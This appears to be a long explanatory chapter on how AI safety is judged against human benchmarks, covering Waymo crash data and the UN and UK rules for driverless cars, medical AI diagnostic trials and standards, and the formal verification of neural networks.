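Waymo supplies the mileage figures, files the crash reports and employs the people who analyse them. It also publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, and NHTSA can act against a company that fails to report. According to Quartz's summary of *Los Angeles Times* reporting, critics want more independent evaluation. They also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that there have been too few severe crashes to draw strong conclusions about them.

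An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction for injuries, but the institute's figure also covers milder crashes. The study needed mileage figures, which few operators other than Waymo publish. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make every operator report its mileage, because crash counts are hard to interpret without it.

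Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the kinds of crashes that automated driving systems and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so Jang could include every company that files reports. He used a language model to sort the written descriptions of 2,450 incidents into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. That sample ends in 2024, which left 828 incidents for the comparison, up to 576 of them driverless.

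Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

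These patterns agree with Waymo's crash rates, which fell least for rear-end collisions. But a change in the mix of crashes cannot show that a company's cars crash less often, and Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless incidents. Abrupt braking by automated cars could also explain the rear-end result, since it could cause other drivers to hit them. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stopped at impact somewhat less often than human-driven ones.

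Jang also shows how much the companies' own wording can affect the classification of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the company's description, identified seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

Jang's most important finding for Waymo's figures is that no one was inside the automated vehicle in about half of driverless crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. In this sample, 28 per cent of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44 per cent of driverless crashes with a passenger aboard and 66 per cent of human crashes. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to everyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is aboard, show a similar reduction.

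The occupancy effect is worth correcting for, but by a rough calculation it is far too small to explain Waymo's result. If every car had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in the proportion that Jang found, the 183 injury crashes would become about 285. That is still 72 per cent fewer than expected, or 59 per cent fewer without the correction for unreported human crashes.

The comparison has other gaps that are harder to fill. It excludes freeways and contains no significant snowfall. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison does not adjust for the time of day because the available human mileage figures are annual averages. It also combines data from every version of Waymo's software.

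### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for one. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If no deaths had occurred over that distance, Waymo would almost have reached the 275 million miles that *Driving to Safety* requires.

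On 19 January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to count the crash because the human statistics also include cars hit while standing still. With one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate for human drivers. A second fatal crash would raise the limit further. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

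The serious-injury figures, which include deaths, provide indirect evidence about fatal crashes. Waymo counts three crashes causing serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. A car that prevents nearly all serious injuries would very likely also prevent many deaths, especially since it avoids speeding and drunk driving. But this is an inference from less severe crashes, which would not reveal a rare fault that kills without first causing many injuries.

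### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for cars that do all of the driving. There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *ADS* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that voted for the Global Technical Regulation. Three countries abstained.

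Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that under the other treaty, each country starts its own process for writing some or all of the text into national law, and must explain why if it cannot.

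Both regulations require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Unlike Regulation 157, they treat this as a general concept and do not reduce it to reaction times. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply the concept, with no approach presumed better than another. One company could use a reference model and another crash rates, and they could be comparing their systems with rather different drivers.

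The evidence looks much more like conventional assurance. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is the organization and procedures it uses to control risk from design to retirement. It must also write a safety case for the driving system, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After release, it must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, report other significant events within a short period, and report wider trends regularly. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks.

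These rules therefore use the human driver as the standard for safety and rely mostly on documents and audits for proof. Consumer Reports accepts the human comparison as a foundation but considers it insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also fears that safety cases in the United States could become companies' unreviewed statements about their own systems, and wants independent experts to check each one. The lack of objective criteria is a serious weakness. Inspectors can reject a poor argument, but the regulations set no crash rate they could use to reject a well-written argument for a mediocre automated driver.

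### Why Britain chose behaviours over a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In a consultation that opened on 17 June 2026, the government proposed to set the standard at exactly the level of a careful and competent driver. It drafted ten principles for how a car should behave. Under these, the car should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, interact safely with vulnerable people and emergency services, and drive only within its design limits.

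Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government's main objection is that no one could show that a car meets the target before ministers have to decide. Collision statistics arrive only after cars are on the road, and Britain has no large driverless fleets. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

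The arithmetic supports the government's position. If British drivers had serious crashes at the same rate as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, 0.21 per million miles, a pilot fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse. Fifty cars each covering 40,000 miles a year would take seven years to drive that far.

The government's positive case for the standard is weaker. It believes that if individual vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible, but the consultation includes no data linking scores on a behavioural assessment to later crashes. The government rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one, yet it admits that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. When an earlier government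 proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against.

After release, ministers must report every year on how the fleet performs, including whether it meets the Act's two aims. Under the draft principles, a developer who uses human data to argue that a car is safe should use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Nobody now collects these figures, so developers would have to find or estimate them. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses to the draft.

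### Waymo and the school buses

A crash rate can miss dangerous driving, as a case in the United States shows. Drivers there must generally stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. At least five occurred after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation after further violations in Austin.

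None of these cases appears in the crash comparison, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's figures for 21 million miles in Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. The cars were much safer overall than the average driver, but they repeatedly broke a rule that protects children.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and the published figures do not show whether Waymo's cars did so more often per bus encountered. But human drivers make this mistake independently of one another, whereas Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is likely to recur wherever another encounters a similar situation. A successful repair also reaches the whole fleet quickly, which is an advantage over human drivers, but the first update in Austin did not stop the violations.

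A reference-driver model would not have found the fault, because it calculates whether a driver avoids a collision and no collision was about to happen. Crash statistics would have revealed it only after a car had hit a child. A behavioural test could have found it beforehand if the examiner had included a school bus and tried enough variations in position, light and traffic. The British draft would cover such a fault under its principle on traffic law.

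The UN regulations rely more on catching such patterns in service, and their drafters are still working out what should happen once one is caught. On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would add an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

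## Comparing medical software with clinicians

A human benchmark is easier to apply in medicine than on the road because a doctor and a program can examine the same scan, while no two drivers meet exactly the same traffic. This advantage depends on someone being able to establish what the patient really has.

### Scoring a diagnosis

The reference standard is the method that investigators treat as giving the true diagnosis. It may be a biopsy, a panel of specialists with better images than the software gets, or follow-up to see who falls ill. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero, so neither figure means much alone. Most diagnostic networks output a score, and lowering the cut-off for disease raises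 sensitivity but reduces specificity. Developers should therefore fix the cut-off before testing the software.

In a multi-reader study, several clinicians read the same set of cases. For example, 15 radiologists might each read 300 scans without the software, then read them again with it some weeks later, when they have mostly forgotten the scans. The analyst compares each radiologist's two scores and averages the differences. The study yields 9,000 readings but contains only 300 patients. Recruiting more radiologists would make the average more precise for those patients, but would not show how well radiologists read other patients' scans.

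In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign patients to be examined by clinicians with or without the software's help, then compare the two groups' outcomes. This tests the whole procedure, including what clinicians do with the software's output. Such trials have to be large when the outcome of interest is rare.

### A non-inferiority test, worked through

Suppose clinicians examine 1,000 patients who have a disease and detect it in 880. The software examines another 1,000 and detects it in 870. The software's sensitivity is 1 percentage point lower. With n patients in each group and sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is:

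(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ is 0.87 and p₂ is 0.88, so the second term is 2.9 points and the interval runs from −3.9 to +1.9. The software could plausibly be 3.9 points worse than the clinicians. It would pass as non-inferior if the investigators had set a margin of 5 points beforehand, but fail if they had set 3. Failing would not prove that the software is worse, since the interval includes zero. With the same 1-point difference, the investigators would need about 2,100 patients in each group to meet the 3-point margin.

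The manufacturer or research team usually proposes, in the study protocol, the margin by which the software may perform worse than clinicians, and a regulator can reject it. Choosing the margin requires a judgment about how much extra harm people will tolerate for a cheaper or more widely available test, which cannot be settled by statistics. A margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity allows up to 50 more missed cases among 1,000 patients with the disease. Manufacturers benefit from a wide margin because it makes the trial smaller and easier to pass. If the first product may be 3 points worse than clinicians, and each later product 3 points worse than the one before, the fourth could be 12 points worse than clinicians.

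### IDx-DR and its fixed thresholds

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program IDx-DR to detect it. This was the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA allowed to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main study behind that decision. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course and then photographed each participant's retinas. The software prompted them to retake poor pictures. Specialist photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these, and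 the majority decided whether a participant had more than mild disease. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial. An outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

The analysis covered 819 participants:

| | Software reported disease | Software reported no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found more than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Experts found mild disease or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

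The observed sensitivity was 87.4 per cent (173/198) and the observed specificity was 89.5 per cent (556/621). The investigators' prespecified statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. It corrected the specificity for a change in recruitment midway through the trial, when the investigators sought out people with high blood sugar to obtain enough cases.

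The trial compared these figures with fixed thresholds, not with a doctor's score. The published summary lists targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, and both results are higher. But the trial's null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, which is strong evidence that the true figure is above 75 per cent but not that it is above 85. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3 per cent, above both 77.5 and 82.5.

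A fixed threshold avoids the need to choose which doctors to compare the device with, a choice that would have mattered a great deal here. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent against the same grading scale. If a device only had to come within 5 points of the lowest figure, it could pass while missing about seven cases in ten. A threshold of 75 per cent still allows one missed case in four, and that figure also needs to be justified. The FDA advised the investigators on the trial's endpoints and statistical tests. One argument for accepting some misses is that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, so for many patients the alternative is no examination.

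The missed cases were also mostly the less dangerous ones. The software flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

Companies still test newer systems in a similar way. The maker of IDx-DR's successor paired it with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two, then ran a new trial at eight primary care practices. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The trials included over 1,200 patients in all and used several experts' readings as the reference. Several of these researchers work for the manufacturer.

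### MASAI, a trial of radiologists with software

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to test software that works alongside radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

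Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after the screening itself found nothing. As Lund University explains, these cancers tend to be more aggressive, and their frequency is a central measure of a screening programme. They also provide a reference standard where doctors cannot perform a biopsy on every healthy woman. The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

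| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had set a margin of 20 per cent, and the upper end of the confidence interval was below the resulting limit of 1.20. The result would not have met a margin of 15 per cent. The 20 per cent margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 19 among the 53,000 women in each group.

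A press release on ecancer, a cancer news site, reported the ratio of 0.88 as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. A trial would need to be more than five times as large for a ratio of 0.88 to be statistically significant.

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but roughly two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with the software and 262 without it, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. If all 76 additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76 instead of 11. Radiologists would probably have found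 some of the rest at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those patients. Other tumours might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The interval-cancer figures cannot show how many tumours belong to each group.

The clearest benefit is less work for radiologists, who did 44 per cent less reading in the software group, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (despite the headline, interval cancers did not increase). That is an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. Non-inferior results with so much less work are a good reason for a health service that is short of radiologists to adopt the software. The trial did not test the software alone, so its results do not justify removing the remaining radiologist.

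### What the scores can hide

A reference standard based on expert opinion contains errors. If three readers are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Even perfect software would then appear to be wrong in almost 3 per cent of cases. Readers may also make the same mistakes. In the IDx-DR trial, an additional scan measuring retinal thickness revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants. The expert readers had recognised it from photographs in only six of them, whereas the software had reported disease in 16. If the readers had missed the swelling and the eye had no other significant damage, the main analysis counted the software's correct warning as a false alarm.

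Results from a laboratory data set may not carry over to a clinic. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87 per cent in the trial, whereas an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 per cent in an earlier laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues partly attribute the difference to poorer photographs by newly trained staff and a less selected group of patients. They also note that the trial's reference standard was stricter, because stereoscopic photographs can show swelling that is invisible in flat ones. Clinicians' scores can also differ between laboratory and clinic, because in a reader study disease is usually more common than in daily work, the reader may have no medical history to consult, and mistakes don't affect patients.

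Software with the same sensitivity and specificity can also produce a larger share of unnecessary referrals in clinics where fewer patients have the disease. About a quarter of the participants in the IDx-DR trial had more than mild disease, and 27 per cent of those the software flagged did not have it. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have more than mild disease, about half of all referrals would be unnecessary.

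Excluding participants can make a result look better than it is. The IDx-DR analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 because the experts' grading was incomplete and 33 because the software could not get usable images. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting them as missed would reduce the observed sensitivity from 87 to 83 per cent, although a clinic could avoid missing them by referring everyone whose images fail. Patients whose eyes are hard to photograph still benefit little from the software's accuracy in other people. The analysis left out 13 per cent of Black participants and 6 per cent of white participants. Abràmoff and colleagues did not find a significant difference by race between the included and excluded groups, but a simple test comparing only Black and white participants gives a p-value of about 0.001.

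A score for one disease also leaves out everything else a doctor might notice. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect this, but an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes could have followed up the finding.

Finally, separate scores for a clinician and software are not enough to predict how the clinician will perform when using the software. Suppose each has a specificity of 90 per cent, the software detects 90 per cent of cancers, the radiologist detects 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the radiologist recalls a patient whenever either of them suspects cancer, they detect 98.5 per cent of cancers, but specificity falls to 81 per cent. If the radiologist recalls a patient only when both suspect cancer, they detect 76.5 per cent, and specificity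 rises to 99 per cent. In practice, radiologists follow neither rule consistently. They may dismiss a correct warning, or search less carefully when the software has found nothing.

The MASAI mammography trial provides the best recent evidence on teams of clinicians and software. Its radiologists detected more cancers with the software and raised no more false alarms, even though many mammograms had one reader instead of two. The trial had no software-only group, so it cannot show how often the radiologists corrected the software's mistakes or overruled it when it was right.

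### The software standard that applies to the same device

Developers of a diagnostic program have to satisfy a process standard as well as a clinical test. For medical software this is normally IEC 62304 (IEC, 2006), which sets out the processes for developing and maintaining software that is a medical device or part of one. Its assurance levels are three safety classes: A if a fault could injure nobody, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class B requires a documented architecture and tests of the separate software units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. A program that screens for a blinding disease would probably be in class C unless safeguards outside the software reduced the risk. The standard is not a law in the United States, but the FDA recognises it, and manufacturers cite conformity with it to support their applications.

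The process checks and the clinical trial find different faults. Suppose a programming error attaches the wrong patient's result to one record in 10,000. A trial with 819 patients has a 92 per cent chance of never encountering the error, but a reviewer who traces the code that handles patient records may well find it. The standard expressly excludes validation and final release of the device, so a developer could follow every step and still produce a retinopathy program whose network misses half the cases. Only clinical evidence would reveal that failure.

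The standard also predates modern neural networks. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the planned revision would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour and extend the scope to healthcare software and AI. The stricter level would cover classes B and C. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, says the working group received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and plans a second. The institute does not expect a final draft until 2028, which could delay publication until 2029. The German edition, which the national standards body DIN (2026) corrected in April, still uses the 2006 text with a 2015 amendment.

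### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, addresses learned components more directly, but it is not final either. It makes nonbinding recommendations about what a manufacturer should submit before selling a device. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it covers data management and performance validation, including when the design of a study should account for how clinician and device perform together. Henry and Forton (2026), who advise companies on designing devices for their users, describe detailed recommendations on the user interface and on how people understand the output. The draft does not replace the FDA's 2023 guidance on software documentation, which King & Spalding, another law firm, says still applies to devices with AI. Manufacturers therefore have to document conventional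 software work in addition to the evidence about the model. In August 2025, the FDA finalized separate guidance on updates that a manufacturer plans in advance.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put completion of the AI draft on its second-priority list, for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. On 1 October 2026, the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). That list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

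By August 2026, the FDA had asked for comments on generative devices, including those built on language models, in a discussion paper that sets no policy. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Such an assessment has the same weakness as a driving test for machines, because examiners can infer less when a model passes than when a person does.

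## Proving properties of a neural network

An examination covers only the cases that the examiner chose. A neural network with frozen weights is a mathematical function, so engineers can sometimes prove that it behaves acceptably on every input in a defined set. Such a proof has the form:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

The property to prove is that a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. X might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most 2 brightness levels (out of 255) in each pixel, and Y might be all outputs in which "pedestrian" gets the highest score. For a greyscale photograph of one million pixels, X contains about 5^1,000,000 images. A program called a verifier searches X for a counterexample, an input whose output falls outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

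### A proof worked by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At least one of the two units is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The property holds because y never exceeds 1.

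Interval bound propagation carries the range of x through the network one step at a time:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row doesn't prove the property, because its upper bound of 2 is above 1.5. The calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Splitting the range at zero rules this out, and y is then at most 1 in each half. The two halves together cover every x, so the property holds.

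A second remedy is to bound each unit with a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, with no splitting. The strongest current verifiers use this method, called linear bound propagation.

Larger networks usually need both remedies, and the computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Halving every input range of a colour image with 150,528 values would create 2^150,528 pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore tend to split on the hidden units, separating the case where a unit's input is positive from the case where it is negative. Within each case, the unit's output is a linear function of its input. A network with n units can still produce 2ⁿ cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential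 growth as the limit on the approach.

Exact methods organise the search so that they rarely need to check every case, and given unlimited time they would always reach an answer for ReLU networks. Branch and bound calculates bounds for one case, discards the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it again. Constraint solving writes the network and the opposite of the property as equations and inequalities, then looks for a solution, which would be a counterexample. Reluplex does this by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets units break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds settled the rest. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method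 is fast in the worst case.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

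Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests leave gaps between one encounter and the next. Because the inputs are physical quantities, Katz and colleagues could write requirements that cover whole regions:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved |
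| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved |
| Six requirements for particular regions | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 unresolved |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away. It took human judgment to establish that the requirement was wrong.

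The 41 proofs in the first row took 110 hours of computing. Researchers now use the same networks as a standard test, with 186 properties to prove or disprove. In 2026, three verifiers each completed the whole test within a limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### The 2026 verification competition

Those results come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds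 with branch and bound and answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but these properties concern small changes to single photographs, and in some of them only one pixel may change. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network in another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, has only 275 parameters. Two tools solved all 80 problems in that benchmark, and no other tool solved more than nine.

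Results on traffic signs are less encouraging. Verification tools were used to check 45 properties of three networks, each stating that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and no tool proved any of them. Two of the networks had read over 95 per cent of German signs correctly in ordinary tests, so high accuracy on a test set evidently does not imply that slightly altered images get the same answer.

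Developers can train a network so that proofs are easier, but at a cost in accuracy. The competition report gives results for networks trained in this way on two standard collections of small photographs:

| Photographs | Allowed change in each pixel value | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

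Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A carmaker that switched to the network in the first row would gain a guarantee for two-thirds of the images, but the network would misclassify many more images overall.

### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size, but gives up certainty. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. This vote is in effect a new classifier, and a theorem limits how easily its answer can change. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. Then no change to the original image smaller than R can alter the answer that would win with unlimited copies:

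R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the rule of three gives a p of at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence. R is then 0.5 × 3.43, or about 1.72. This allows all 150,528 values of a colour image to change by roughly one brightness level each. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent reduces R to 1.60.

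The theorem is exact, but p is an estimate from a sample, so the certificate for any one image may be wrong. The first calculation allows a 5 per cent chance of this. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network underneath. A car that used the vote to process 30 images a second, with 10,000 copies of each, would have to run the network 300,000 times a second. Heavy noise also hides detail, which lowers accuracy.

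Smoothing requires only the network's outputs, so it can be used where exact methods run out of time. Some competition tools offer a different sampling method, conformal prediction, for the same reason. Ladner and colleagues note that, in one of these tools, conformal prediction scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### What the proofs leave out

The most serious limit is the choice of X. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like, so X cannot be "all images containing a pedestrian". Researchers instead prove robustness around particular photographs. A car's image of a new pedestrian will almost never match one of those photographs to within 2 brightness levels at every pixel, so even proofs around 10,000 photographs leave almost all real images uncovered.

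Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust because its answer never changes. Requiring the right answer for each labelled photograph and small variations of it excludes that network. But a detector that misses every wheelchair user could still pass if the photographs show only people on foot.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude from such problems that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They argue that verifiers cannot cope with large networks, that many desirable properties have no formal specification, and that failures of learned components are so easy to find that a perfect component is not a realistic hope. They propose statistical guarantees instead. The VGG-16 result somewhat weakens the first objection, but faster verifiers do not supply the missing specifications.

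One way to define X is with a second network that generates images. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image with a vehicle at that distance ahead. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as one network with five inputs and checks every image that the generator can produce from a given range of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a property is much closer to a useful requirement than robustness to altered pixels. Developers still have to show by testing that the generator covers what cameras see on real roads, but this is more manageable than the original problem.

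Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but the computer in a car or aircraft rounds every result. Verifiers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a valid proof.

In the 2026 competition, on a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and another tool, PyRAT, for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one question. Their rules permit this when the counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

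Engineers can largely close this gap by proving slightly more than they need. If rounding can shift a score by at most 0.001, they can prove the score stays at least 0.002 above its threshold. They also have to verify the weights that will run, after any conversion to 8-bit numbers. PyRAT's developers say its bounds already allow for rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

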